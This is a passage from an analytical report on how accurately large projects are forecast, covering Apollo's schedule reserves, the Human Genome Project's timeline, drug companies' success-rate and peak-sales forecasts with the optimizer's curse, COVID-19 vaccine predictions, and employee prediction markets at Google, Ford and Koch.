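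Apollo therefore met its date but not its budget. It cost 3.7 times Low's estimate, more than twice Fleming's and 1.3 times Webb's. Webb's estimate was a little more accurate than that ratio implies, because the final cost also includes five landings after the first and some inflation. The outside scientists were too pessimistic about both cost and time.

### Two dates for one landing

The draft of Kennedy's speech called for a Moon landing in 1967. Seamans and his colleagues were "aghast", although Fleming's team was about to report that 1967 was feasible. Webb persuaded the White House to change the goal to the end of the decade, but NASA kept 1967 as its working target.

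In September 1962 Kennedy asked about speeding up Apollo, and the next month NASA (1962) explained the two dates in a letter that Webb signed. NASA put the chance of meeting a target set so far ahead at "no better than fifty-fifty", but called the odds of landing within the decade "excellent". It had deliberately chosen a difficult date to drive the work. That November, the budget office's *Memorandum for the President* also warned Kennedy that the schedule was not a forecast and that he should expect it to slip by as much as a year.

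Measured from the letter, the late-1967 target has a slip factor of about 1.3, close to the average overrun that Prince later found for NASA missions. The promise to land by the end of 1969 has a slip factor of 0.95. The later deadline gave NASA 30 percent more time than the 1967 target, and the landing needed 24 percent more. The staff's forecast was about as optimistic as usual, but Webb had allowed for that before anyone announced a date.

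### The forecast that changed the plan

NASA nearly used up its allowance for delays. In *The Journey to Tranquility Base*, tgangale1 (2019), a blogger who managed satellite projects for the US Air Force, traces the planned landing date through NASA's schedules. In December 1961 NASA planned to land in mid-1967, two and a half years before the deadline. The date moved around after that, and in three months of 1963 it slipped by a year, to October 1968.

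George Mueller took over the crewed programme that September. He asked two experienced NASA engineers, John Disher and Adelbert Tischler, for a private assessment. They told him NASA was unlikely to land anyone within the decade at an acceptable risk. They expected a first attempt in late 1971 and put the odds of meeting Kennedy's deadline at about one in ten.

Rocket engineers normally flew a new first stage with dummy stages on top, then added the real upper stages one at a time over several launches. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, a memo dated 31 October 1963, Mueller instead told NASA's centres to fly the Saturn V with every stage live and a complete spacecraft from its first launch, which became known as all-up testing. He also told them to plan on two successful flights before putting a crew aboard, though the official schedule allowed for six.

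Flying all the new stages together risked a failure that would be harder to trace and would destroy more hardware. But a successful first flight would test every stage, and if the first stage failed, the only extra loss would be the real upper stages flown in place of dummies.

The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967, ten months later than Mueller's memo had scheduled. By then the program had no time to spare. A fire during a ground test in January had killed three astronauts, and redesigning their capsule took about a year and a half. Fleming's date of 1967 had assumed no major catastrophe. A November 1967 schedule put the first landing attempt on the ninth Saturn V, in December 1969.

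The sixth Saturn V launched the first Moon landing mission in July 1969. Mueller's schedule had launches two months apart, so three more flights would have taken about six months, and NASA had just over five left before its deadline. All-up testing accounts for only part of the time saved. When the lunar lander fell behind in 1968, NASA kept the later missions on schedule by sending Apollo 8 around the Moon without one. On the second Saturn V flight, two second-stage engines shut down early and the third stage failed to restart. NASA still put the Apollo 8 crew on the next Saturn V, a risk that Mueller's rule did not obviously allow.

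Disher and Tischler's date was two years too late, but it shouldn't count as a bad forecast, because it assumed the existing plan and budget, and Mueller dropped that plan because of what they told him. ITER's managers also had a later schedule from their own staff, but they kept the official one.

### The genome project

The Human Genome Project set out to read the order of the roughly three billion chemical units, or bases, in human DNA. The US National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy started it in October 1990 and planned to spend about $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion in all.

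The budget would not have covered the work at 1990 prices. Reading a base cost at least $2, and by some estimates as much as $10, so a single copy of the genome would have cost at least twice the whole budget. The planners put off most of the sequencing until it was cheap. They spent the first years working to cut the price to 50 cents a base and making maps of the chromosomes to show where each piece of sequence belonged.

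This made the project look hopelessly late. In 1998, eight years in, the laboratories had finished only around 5 percent of the sequence, and at that average pace the rest would have taken more than a century. The price trend was less worrying. The price fell to under 9 cents by late 2002, halving about every two years, roughly the rate at which Moore's chips improved.

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the company that made the leading sequencing machines announced a private rival, soon named Celera. They proposed to sequence the genome in three years for $200 million to $300 million. The public laboratories cut DNA into large pieces, mapped them, and sequenced each one. Celera would skip the mapping, shred the whole genome into small fragments, read them, and use computers to order them by matching their overlaps.

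That autumn the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to the end of 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. The following March it moved the draft's target date up to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June 2000, and the public project declared the sequence finished on 14 April 2003.

| Public project's forecast | Date forecast | Outcome | Slip factor |
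|---|---|---|---|
| October 1990, whole project | September 2005 | April 2003 | 0.84 |
| October 1998, finished sequence | End of 2003 | April 2003 | 0.86 |
| October 1998, working draft | End of 2001 | June 2000 | 0.5 |

Competition from Celera probably brought the draft forward, because the public project's managers reorganised their work to produce one. It is harder to say how much competition sped up the finished sequence. A new generation of sequencing machines came out at about the same time, and Celera's parent company sold them to both sides. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, also increased its funding just after Celera's announcement. Celera used the public data in its own assembly, so its low cost doesn't show what the job would have cost Celera alone.

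The American government spent $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars on the Human Genome Project, a little under budget. That figure includes work on maps and the genomes of other species, but excludes spending by the Wellcome Trust, whose laboratory near Cambridge did nearly a third of the sequencing.

### What "finished" left out

The 2003 sequence had fewer than 400 gaps, compared with about 150,000 in the draft, and fewer than one error per 10,000 bases. It covered 99 percent of the part of the genome that contains most genes, which makes up about 92 percent of the whole genome.

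The missing 8 percent was mostly repetitive DNA, including the centromeres, where the two halves of a copied chromosome join. The machines of the time read several hundred bases at once, and fragments that short fit equally well in many places when a pattern repeats for millions of bases. The gaps remained until machines could read tens of thousands of bases at once. In 2022 the international Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published a sequence without gaps, adding nearly 200 million bases. The cells it used had no Y chromosome, so the complete Y sequence followed in 2023.

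Counting from 1990 to 2022 gives a slip factor of 2.1. The project's leaders had sound reasons for stopping in 2003, since most of the medical value was in the part they had finished, and the machines of the time could not have closed the gaps even with more money. They also said openly what was missing. But whether the project finished early or took twice as long as planned depends on what counts as finished, and its leaders chose the point where their methods stopped working. Apollo's managers had less freedom to choose, because Kennedy had publicly asked for a man to be landed on the Moon and brought back.

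### Testing the explanations

Both projects had a definite end point. Apollo had to land one crew and bring it home, and the first landing would count whatever it cost to repeat, whereas the Shuttle had to fly cheaply for decades. A clear goal makes it possible to leave things out, but it isn't enough to meet a date. Livermore's definition of ignition was at least as precise, and the campaign to reach it by 2012 failed. NASA also planned to return astronauts to the Moon in 2024. NASA Watch's *High cost, lack of support spell trouble for 2024 Moon landing plan* reported that the agency would need as much as $8 billion more a year to do it, and NASA missed the date.

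Reserves seem to have helped Apollo a great deal, since it would have missed its date without the two extra years. But few people choose the size of a reserve well. Butts and Linton note that NASA's 1972 estimate for the Shuttle included 20 percent for overruns, but this did not cover the flight rate, where nearly all the error was. Orion's managers thought it had a 70 percent chance of meeting its date. The genome project had no reserve like Webb's, and its slack came from a price that fell much further than the planners had assumed.

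Money is a more likely explanation for why both projects met their dates. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* shows that spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, and argues that few NASA programmes since have had the money they needed when they needed it. Webb's $20 billion estimate also mattered, because it had given Congress a large figure before the bills came in. American spending on the genome also rose as sequencing got under way, from under $100 million in 1990 to over $400 million in 2003. But the Manhattan Project missed its early dates despite having all the money it could use. A project can also get more money because it has overrun. The James Webb Space Telescope, named after the administrator, was first estimated to cost $1 billion and launch in 2007, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *The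 Next Great Observatory* (2011). Aerospace America reports that it dominated NASA's astrophysics budget for a decade longer than planned and cost $8.8 billion to develop. It launched in December 2021.

Parallel technical routes explain less about why the two projects met their dates than one might expect. Such routes saved the atomic bomb project when the plutonium gun failed, but Apollo's managers compared three ways of reaching the Moon on paper, chose one in 1962 and built only that. Webb wrote to Kennedy that a crash programme for 1966 would need extra measures, including developing alternative components side by side. Two methods competed to sequence the genome, but only because a rival to the Human Genome Project appeared in its eighth year.

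Both projects could also measure their progress task by task, but so could ITER, which had a detailed schedule for every component, and Uber, which counted how often its drivers took over. The genome project had an advantage over ITER and Uber because each laboratory could sequence its share of a chromosome even if others were late, and the project could estimate its remaining cost from the price per base. Apollo's parts had to fit together, as ITER's do, but it met its date because managers changed the order of the flights when a part was late.

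### What two chosen successes can prove

Apollo and the Human Genome Project are in this section because they met their dates, so anything they share is open to the selection problem that distorts collections of famous forecasts. A shared feature is evidence only if late projects have it less often, which these two projects cannot show. Suppose, using invented figures, that one large project in ten finishes on time and that all of those have a fixed end point. If 80 percent of late projects also have one, a project with a fixed end point has a 12 percent chance of being on time, barely better than the average. If only 20 percent of late projects have one, the chance is 36 percent. Even a feature that only half of all successful projects have would appear in both Apollo and the Human Genome Project a quarter of the time.

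Apollo does show, however, that a government project with new technology, a political deadline and hundreds of contractors can finish on time. Both projects also show that planners can set aside a reserve of the right size, but not that they can know the right size beforehand. Webb's discount was a guess, and there is no record of administrators who made similar guesses on projects that Congress then refused to fund.

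*Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* argues that Apollo succeeded despite poor odds because NASA worked obsessively to reduce risk, but that the agency concluded its risk analysts had been too pessimistic. It then largely gave up such analysis and built the Shuttle without a way for the crew to escape. This account of the Shuttle is probably too simple, since its designers were also short of money, but Apollo's six Moon landings may help explain why NASA managers told Feynman that the chance of losing a Shuttle was 1 in 100,000.

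## Drug company forecasts and the error that comes from picking winners

A large drug company has dozens of drugs in trials at once and makes forecasts about each of them, whereas a NASA manager might launch one new capsule in a career. The two most important forecasts are the probability of technical success, which is the chance that a drug will get through its remaining trials and win approval, and peak sales, which are its highest annual sales if approved. Companies multiply the two, subtract costs, and use the result to decide which drugs to keep funding.

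### The chance that a drug works

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I checks safety in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase II gives the drug to patients and looks for signs that it works. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in much larger groups. The company then applies to a regulator for approval.

The trade group BIO and two data firms counted how often drugs passed each step of development from 2006 to 2015. Their analysis covered 7,455 programmes at 1,103 companies, according to *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*. BIO later repeated the count for 2011 to 2020.

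| Step | 2006–2015 | 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I to phase II | 63.2% | 52.0% |
| Phase II to phase III | 30.7% | 28.9% |
| Phase III to application | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Application to approval | 85.3% | 90.6% |
| All four steps | 9.6% | 7.9% |

The last row, the overall success rate, is the product of the others. It depends a good deal on how one counts, and also on the disease. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, used records on over 21,000 compounds and got 13.8 percent, partly because they assumed that a drug with a phase III trial and no recorded phase II trial must have passed phase II. Psychiatric drugs had a rate of 6.2 percent in the 2006–2015 data, and cancer drugs had only 3.4 percent in Wong and colleagues' data.

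Companies often start from a historical success rate and adjust it by judgement for the drug in question. In *Improving the assessment of the probability of success in late stage* (2021), statisticians mostly at Novartis complain that the basis for these adjustments is hard to see. Small adjustments compound across phases. If a team raises the 2006–2015 success rate for each clinical phase by a fifth, which would be easy to defend in a meeting, the overall chance of success rises from 9.6 to 16.6 percent.

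Another traditional method, as *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* notes, is to use the statistical power of the next trial as the forecast. A trial with 90 percent power has a 90 percent chance of a significant result if the drug's effect is as large as the designers assumed. But the assumption usually comes from phase II, which measured the effect imprecisely. Suppose the phase II estimate was twice its standard error (the typical size of its random error). With 90 percent power, the assumed effect is 3.24 phase III standard errors, so the phase II standard error is half that, or 1.62. The phase III result then has a mean of 3.24 and a variance of 1 + 1.62² = 3.62, which gives it a 75 percent chance of passing the usual threshold of 1.96.

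The Novartis statisticians combine the two approaches. They turn the industry success rate into a starting belief about the drug's effect, update it with the company's phase II data, and calculate how often the drug would succeed in every phase III trial without a serious safety problem, win approval, and work well enough that health systems would pay for it. If phase II did not measure the outcome that phase III will test, they ask experts. They did this in a pilot with an asthma drug, because nobody had data on how well it prevented severe attacks.

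Outsiders can't easily check how accurate drug companies' internal probabilities are. AstraZeneca, Novartis and Pfizer do not seem to have published a record of how theirs turned out. Eli Lilly, which has also let employees bet on its drug candidates, has long kept such a record. *Probability Assessments to Support Portfolio Management at Eli Lilly* (Persinger and Andersen, 2025) evaluates 26 years of it.

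A company needs about 84 results to tell a true success rate of 20 percent from a forecast of 30 percent, if the gap must be two standard errors (4 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² = 84). At ten results a year on drugs it rated at 30 percent, that would take more than eight years. Companies also drop some drugs for commercial reasons, and those forecasts can't be checked.

### Peak sales

To forecast a drug's peak sales, a company estimates how many people have the disease, how many of them doctors will treat, what share will get this drug, for how long, and at what price. It multiplies these estimates, so their errors compound. If the five estimates are each independently off by about a quarter, the forecast is typically off by a factor of about 1.7.

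Group H (2013), a consultancy that advises drug companies, recommends having finance, regulatory, clinical, pricing and marketing staff agree on one forecast to remove bias. Companies seldom find out whether this works, because peak sales can be more than ten years away, and by then the forecasters have moved on and the data behind the forecast may be lost (Group H, *How accurate are long term sales forecasts?*, 2017).

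The best-known check of drug sales forecasts is *Pharmaceutical forecasting* (2013), by Cha, Rifai and Sarraf of the consultancy McKinsey. They compared 1,700 forecasts for 260 drugs launched from 2002 to 2011 with the drugs' actual sales. Fierce Pharma, a trade news site, reports that more than 60 percent of the forecasts were over 40 percent too high or too low. The error was 71 percent a year before launch, 58 percent at launch, and still 45 percent six years after launch. Forecasts were no better for drugs that launched after a similar drug.

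These were consensus forecasts by stock market analysts, so they don't show how accurate the companies' own forecasts were, but they do suggest a limit on what private information could add. Six years after launch, analysts can see almost everything about a drug's sales that its maker can, yet their forecasts of peak sales were still badly wrong. Much of the error must come from things neither analysts nor companies can see, such as a competitor's next drug or a use that nobody has tested yet. Cancer drugs, which often win approval for further uses, tended to beat the forecasts.

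According to Deloitte, 36 percent of 149 drugs launched in the United States from 2012 to 2017 fell short of analysts' first-year expectations and 26 percent far exceeded them. A study by L.E.K. Consulting, reported in Fierce Pharma's *Failure to launch?*, found that about half of all launches over 15 years fell more than 20 percent short of analysts' forecasts.

That last result could come from unbiased forecasts as well as from optimism bias. A few drugs sell far more than the rest, which pulls average sales above those of the typical drug. If sales follow a lognormal distribution in which two thirds of drugs land between half and twice the median, the median is about 20 percent below the mean. Even if an analyst correctly forecast the mean every time, half the drugs would fall at least that far short of the forecast.

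### The optimizer's curse

Even a company with unbiased forecasts for every drug should expect the drugs it picks to do worse than forecast. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. A drug reaches the top of the list partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happened to be too high, so choosing the top drug favours overestimates. Livermore's designers took this risk when they used the same codes to choose a fusion target and to predict its performance.

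Suppose a company has 100 candidates whose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The company's estimate of each is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Half the variance in the estimates comes from noise, so the true value of the candidate with the highest estimate is on average half that, or 1.77.

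| Candidates | Score of the best-looking one | Its true value | Value of the truly best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Screening more candidates still helps, because the drug chosen is better on average, even though its score overstates its value by more. The company goes wrong when it uses the raw scores to decide how much to spend. Suppose a drug needs a true value of 2 to cover the cost of its trials. Among 100 candidates, about eight will score above 2, but those eight are worth only 1.3 on average, so a company that funds them all loses money on them as a group.

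A careful insider would correct each estimate by shrinking it toward μ, the average of its group. The estimate gets the weight w = σ² / (σ² + s²) and μ gets the rest, where σ is the standard deviation of the true values and s is that of the noise. In the example, w is one half, the best candidate's corrected value is 1.77, and a candidate would have to score 4 before the company should spend money on it.

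Shrinking the estimates can change which drug ranks first, but only if some estimates are noisier than others. A drug that scores 3 on weak evidence (s = 2) has a corrected value of 0.6, while one that scores 1.5 on strong evidence (s = 0.5) has a corrected value of 1.2. Since a novel drug usually has weaker evidence than a variation on a proven one, shrinkage tends to favour the variation. A company that dislikes this might reasonably pay for another small trial of the novel drug before dropping it.

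The correction is only as good as the assumed μ and σ, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) also points out. If the company assumes its candidates average 0 when they really average −1, the corrected values in this example are still half a point too high.

Smith and Winkler themselves underestimated the disappointment. In an example with three options, each estimated with an error of standard deviation 1, they calculated that the chosen option would fall short by 0.22 on average when the true values were one unit apart. After a consultant, Tim Nieman, drew attention to the numbers, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure to 0.54 in *Correction to*. A chooser in this example picks the best option 73 percent of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value on average.

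The curse also applies between trial phases, because a company takes a drug into phase III when its phase II result looks good. In the phase III example above, halving the phase II estimate cuts the assumed effect from 3.24 to 1.62 and the chance of success from 75 percent to 41 percent. The share of drugs that get from phase III to an application is 58 percent, which is between those two percentages and well below the 90 percent implied by the trial's power.

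The problem is worse for sales forecasts. Timmerman Report, a biotechnology newsletter, cites a Boston Consulting Group study that found essentially no correlation between the peak sales predicted for a drug at its approval and its actual peak sales. If that is right, w is close to zero, and the best forecast for any drug is the average for all of them. The newsletter criticised Novartis for bringing sales forecasts into early research decisions. Mark Fishman, a former head of its research institutes, had deliberately kept them out.

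### AstraZeneca's reforms

Shrinking the estimates corrects what a company expects from its drugs, but better evidence helps it choose better drugs. In the 100-candidate example, halving the noise raises the average true value of the best-looking drug from 1.77 to 2.24.

After poor results, AstraZeneca reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010. It found that 73 percent of phase II projects with genetic evidence linking the drug's target to the disease were still active or had succeeded, compared with 43 percent of the rest. From 2011 it judged projects by the "5Rs": the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. In 2018 Paul Morgan and colleagues at the company reported that the success rate from choosing a drug candidate to completing phase III had risen from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016.

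It is hard to know how much of that improvement the 5Rs caused. AstraZeneca started below the industry average, and a company that reforms after an unusually bad period will probably improve somewhat anyway. *The endless frontier?* studies an industry-wide rise in research productivity over roughly the same years. AstraZeneca also ran fewer projects, and a company can raise its success rate by dropping the risky ones, some of which would have worked. AstraZeneca's own employees reported the improvement. Still, a nearly fivefold rise is a lot to attribute to luck and the industry trend, and the genetic evidence plausibly explains some of it.

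There is less evidence so far that formal probability methods like Novartis's forecast well, though their developers have explained how they work. A fair test would measure their calibration over many years rather than compare drug success rates before and after a company adopts them, because a better probability doesn't make a drug work.

### COVID-19 vaccines

In early 2020 several companies said they could have a COVID-19 vaccine ready within the year. Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious disease expert, was saying that the best case was 12 to 18 months. In March Moderna raised the possibility of vaccinating health workers under an emergency authorisation as early as the autumn (Endpoints News, *Moderna CEO Stéphane Bancel outlines a short path for emergency use*). On 9 April, before testing any COVID-19 vaccine in people, Pfizer and its German partner, BioNTech, said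 they could potentially supply millions of doses by the end of 2020 (BioNTech, 2020).

US regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Pfizer met its forecast date, while Moderna's slip factor is between 1.0 and 1.5, depending on whether one counts from the start or the end of autumn.

In late June and early July 2020, Jonathan Kimmelman's group at McGill University asked 28 vaccine specialists for their own forecast dates. Twenty worked in universities and six in industry. The forecasts below come from Kish (2020), in *McGill-CMU Study*. The slip factors use the time from 1 July to the best guess.

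| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial of 5,000 or more people reports | Dec 2020 | Mar 2021 | Jul 2021 | Nov 2020 | 0.5 |
| Vaccine for people at highest risk | Feb 2021 | Mar/Apr 2021 | Dec 2021 | Dec 2020 | 0.6 |
| Vaccine for the general public | Jun 2021 | Sep/Oct 2021 | Jul 2022 | Apr 2021 (US) | 0.6 |

All three milestones came before the experts' average "soonest" date. In *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020), the experts also put a 40 percent chance on the first large trial failing and a 30 percent chance on the first widely used vaccine getting the regulator's most serious safety warning. Neither happened, which was unsurprising at those odds.

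Expertise alone made little difference to the dates. When the group put the same questions to about 2,000 members of the public, the median guess for general availability was August 2021 in the United States and September in Canada (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022, *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*). Professional forecasters were also too cautious. BloombergQuint reports that in May 2020 forecasters at the company Good Judgment, who had no inside information, gave a 9 percent chance that the United States would distribute enough doses for 25 million people by the end of March 2021. The country passed that number in early February.

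The least accurate forecast was also the most recent. For *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 experts, used their estimates to simulate every known vaccine project, and published the results in October. They gave less than a 2 percent chance that a strict regulator would approve a vaccine in 2020. Emergency authorisations did not count, but conditional approvals did, and the European Union granted Pfizer's vaccine one on 21 December (Pfizer (2020)). That forecast has a Brier score of about 1.9, where 2 is the worst possible. They also expected it would probably take more than a year to make enough vaccine for the world's 50 million medical staff. By early February 2021, people around the world had received 100 million doses.

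McDonnell and colleagues had warned that most forecasts came from governments and companies with "strong incentives to show they are making progress". The warning was sensible and would have helped readers of the Uber or Shuttle forecasts. The researchers also showed the experts historical success rates and durations first, then asked them to adjust, as Kahneman and Tversky recommend.

Earlier vaccines were a poor reference class for forecasting COVID-19 vaccines. They had usually taken many years, largely because companies finished and paid for each phase before starting the next. In 2020 governments took on much of the financial risk, so companies overlapped the phases and made doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Moderna told Congress that it had delivered 17.8 million doses by the end of December (House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021)), about two weeks after its vaccine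 was authorised. The companies knew which steps they planned to overlap and how long each would take. The overlap was public knowledge, but outsiders seem to have allowed too little for it.

The trials also finished sooner because infections were common in the United States that autumn, and a vaccine trial produces results only once enough volunteers have caught the disease. The vaccines were around 95 percent effective, far better than most people had expected, so the results were clear as soon as they came in.

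Part of the companies' advantage comes from how they phrased their forecasts. Pfizer's date was "subject to technical success", so it applied only if the vaccine worked. The experts were asked when a vaccine would arrive, and some of them must have allowed for a first failure. Like the 1976 fusion plan, Pfizer's announcement did not include a probability of success, and in April 2020 the company had no human data from which to estimate one. When a technology succeeds, a forecaster who left out the chance of failure looks more accurate than one who allowed for it.

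Some outsiders predicted vaccine timing accurately from public information. A forecaster writing in UnHerd recalls predicting in August 2020 that the United States would have distributed enough doses for 25 million people around February 2021, which is when it happened. McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu pooled predictions from trained forecasters and vaccine experts between July and September 2020. The pooled forecast was accurate about when US regulators would approve a vaccine but underestimated how well the vaccines would work.

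By September 2020 Pfizer had thousands of volunteers in its Covid-19 vaccine trial and could count infections as they came in. It expected a result by the end of October, up to 100 million doses in 2020 and about 1.3 billion in 2021. The result came on 9 November. Shortages of raw materials made the company cut its 2020 forecast to 50 million doses, but in 2021 it made about three billion.

Pfizer and Moderna are also the developers people remember. A table by the health advocacy group AVAC (2023) lists twelve leading developers as of mid-December 2020. Merck and the University of Queensland soon gave up on their vaccines, and CureVac's first one did poorly in its main trial. AstraZeneca was supposed to have up to 30 million doses ready for Britain by September 2020, but British regulators did not authorise its vaccine until 30 December. Sanofi and GSK, two of the largest vaccine makers,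 found that their vaccine contained too little of its active ingredient to protect older people, and moved their target date from the middle to the last quarter of 2021 (Medical Xpress, 2020). The European Union approved a reworked version in November 2022, which gives the revised date a slip factor of about 2.1.

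## Employees who bet on their own company's projects

Eli Lilly ran an internal prediction market in which employees bet on its drug candidates. Google, Ford, Microsoft, Siemens and many other large companies have also tried internal prediction markets. The companies hope that an employee who knows a project is in trouble, but would rather not tell the boss, will bet against it.

### How a bet becomes a probability

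Employees in Google's markets bet on questions with two to five possible answers, such as whether a product would launch by the end of the quarter. They could buy a security for each answer, which paid one unit of play money if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. If the security for "yes" trades at 0.40, an employee who thinks the chance is 60 percent expects to gain 0.20 on each one, and buying pushes the price up. An employee who thinks the chance is 30 percent sells, which pushes the price down. When nobody wants to trade any more, the price is roughly the probability at which the traders' bets balance.

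In a small market there may be nobody to trade with, so Ford used software that always quotes a price, raising it after each purchase and lowering it after each sale. The software followed a formula by the economist Robin Hanson. A trader who moves the price from p to r receives b × ln(r/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it does not, where b sets the size of the stakes and a negative number is a loss. For a trader who believes the chance is q, the expected gain is

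b × [q ln(r/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))].

Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, as with the Brier score, traders do best on average by being honest, which here means moving the price to the probability they believe. If the rule's liquidity parameter, b, is 100, a trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 wins 47 units if the event happens and loses 92 if it doesn't.

Other kinds of bet reveal other features of traders' expectations (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004, *Prediction Markets*). The price of a security that pays in proportion to next week's sales gives the average sales that traders expect. If traders instead bet at even odds on whether sales will pass a threshold, and the threshold moves until the two sides balance, the final threshold gives the median of their forecasts.

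### The markets at three firms

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), the largest study of such markets, analysed trading at Google, Ford and an unnamed basic materials company. A 2013 draft with the same title identified that company as Koch Industries. The details below come from the draft.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
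| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Prizes | Raffle worth $10,000 a quarter | A few $100 gift certificates | None, but the firm publicised the best traders |

Google opened its markets to all employees. Most of the serious questions were about the company's quarterly objectives, such as how many people would use Gmail or whether a project would finish on time. A third of all questions were just for fun. Ford invited staff in marketing, engineering and design to forecast weekly sales of six models and whether focus groups would like proposed features such as an in-car vacuum cleaner. Koch asked a hand-picked group to forecast events outside the company, including elections, unemployment and the price of spandex in China.

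Cowgill helped set up Google's markets while he worked there and later received research funding from the company, so he had some reason to want the markets to look good.

### Markets against company experts

Ford has long employed experts to forecast sales so it can order parts and plan production. The employee betting market's forecasts had a mean squared error 25 percent lower than the experts'. The p-value was 0.104, which means that if the two methods were equally accurate, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten. The comparison covered just 78 forecasts, for six vehicle models over 13 weeks, so the result is only suggestive.

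The experts still had information that the traders lacked. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the combination of the two forecasts that best fitted actual sales gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the experts 0.38. Most of the traders could not see the official forecast, so Ford could have gained by combining it with the market's.

Because Google and Koch had no official forecasts to compare with market prices, the organisers asked an expert, such as the product manager for Gmail, to divide the possible results into ranges that looked equally likely. The middle of those ranges serves as the expert's median forecast. At Google, prices from the first day of trading had a mean squared error 27 percent lower than the experts' forecasts, and at Koch it was 8 to 9 percent lower. The statistical evidence for these differences is much stronger than for Ford's, but the test was easier because the traders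 could see the ranges and so started from the expert's forecast. The experts may also have put less effort into setting ranges than Ford's experts put into forecasting sales.

Smaller trials had similar results. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, in a review of corporate prediction markets for a lending company, report that traders at Siemens in the 1990s forecast that a software project would certainly miss its deadline while the firm's planning tools still showed that it could be met. At Hewlett-Packard, traders forecast printer sales better than the company did. Both companies used real money and only 20 to 60 traders. Intel ran a related betting system on its own sales for longer. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Betting markets inside corporations* (2017), its forecasts were often more accurate than the official ones, especially over short horizons.

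The Siemens result is one correct forecast about one project, which is weak evidence. Yagudin and colleagues also think that academics have oversold the markets, which beat the planning methods of twenty years ago but would now compete with better ones. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Corporate prediction markets work well, given time* (2015) points out that researchers could study only markets that had lasted a while at firms willing to share the data.

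### How optimistic Google's employees were

Google's traders were too optimistic about Google. In an earlier paper on the same markets, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that securities for good outcomes were overpriced by about 10 percentage points compared with neutral ones. The gap was wider for questions with only two answers. There the average trade put a 46 percent chance on the outcome that was better for Google, which happened only 20 percent of the time. (Both figures count each trade equally, so busy markets weigh more.)

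Traders were too optimistic mainly about things employees controlled. In markets on whether projects would finish on schedule, the good outcome was overpriced by about 24 points. Traders showed no clear optimism about demand for Google's products and were somewhat pessimistic about outside news. Koch's traders, who bet only on outside events, showed almost no bias.

Google's share price more than tripled over the period, and most of the rise came in 2005, when the traders were most over-optimistic. This suggests that the pattern wasn't just the result of Google having a worse couple of years than anyone could reasonably have expected.

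The bias shrank over time. Good outcomes were overpriced by about 21 points in 2005, 3 points in 2006 and 9 points in 2007, and the last two figures are not clearly different from zero. Prices were also too extreme at first. On average, about two of every 10 points by which a price differed from an even split among the answers were unjustified, but this error had also faded by the end. Traders who had done well in the past tended to bet against both errors and keep trading, while less successful ones dropped out. Most large projects don't remove poor forecasters this way, since managers whose schedules have been too optimistic can keep writing them.

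New employees were more optimistic than the rest, especially about deadlines and demand. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they may have mistaken the company's targets for forecasts. Google advised its staff to set objectives that they would meet only about 65 percent of the time.

Employees' optimistic bias was also about 4 points larger after a day when Google's stock rose by 2 percent, a fairly ordinary move, and the effect was gone a day later. This looks more like mood than calculation, because an employee betting on a project to impress the boss would have had no reason to bet more after a good day on the stock market.

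#### What changed about Ford between the draft and the published paper

In their 2013 draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz reported an optimism bias at both Google and Ford, but the 2015 abstract mentions only Google. The Ford result came from the markets on car features, where traders badly overestimated features that had mixed support among employees. None of those features reached the required level of interest in the focus groups. But traders at Ford could bet on a good outcome only by buying, so the data cannot separate optimism from a preference for buying over selling. The evidence also covered only the first 15 days, after which Ford changed the rules so that bets paid out according to the final market price instead of the focus groups' answers. The published text, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015), still reports a different bias at Ford, where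 prices strayed too far from past sales. Google is therefore the only one of the three firms with solid evidence of optimism.

### Project members and their colleagues

Nearly everyone who traded in Google's internal prediction markets was an insider by the definition this report uses for other technologies. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could distinguish among these traders because they had records of who worked on which project and a survey of who was friends with whom.

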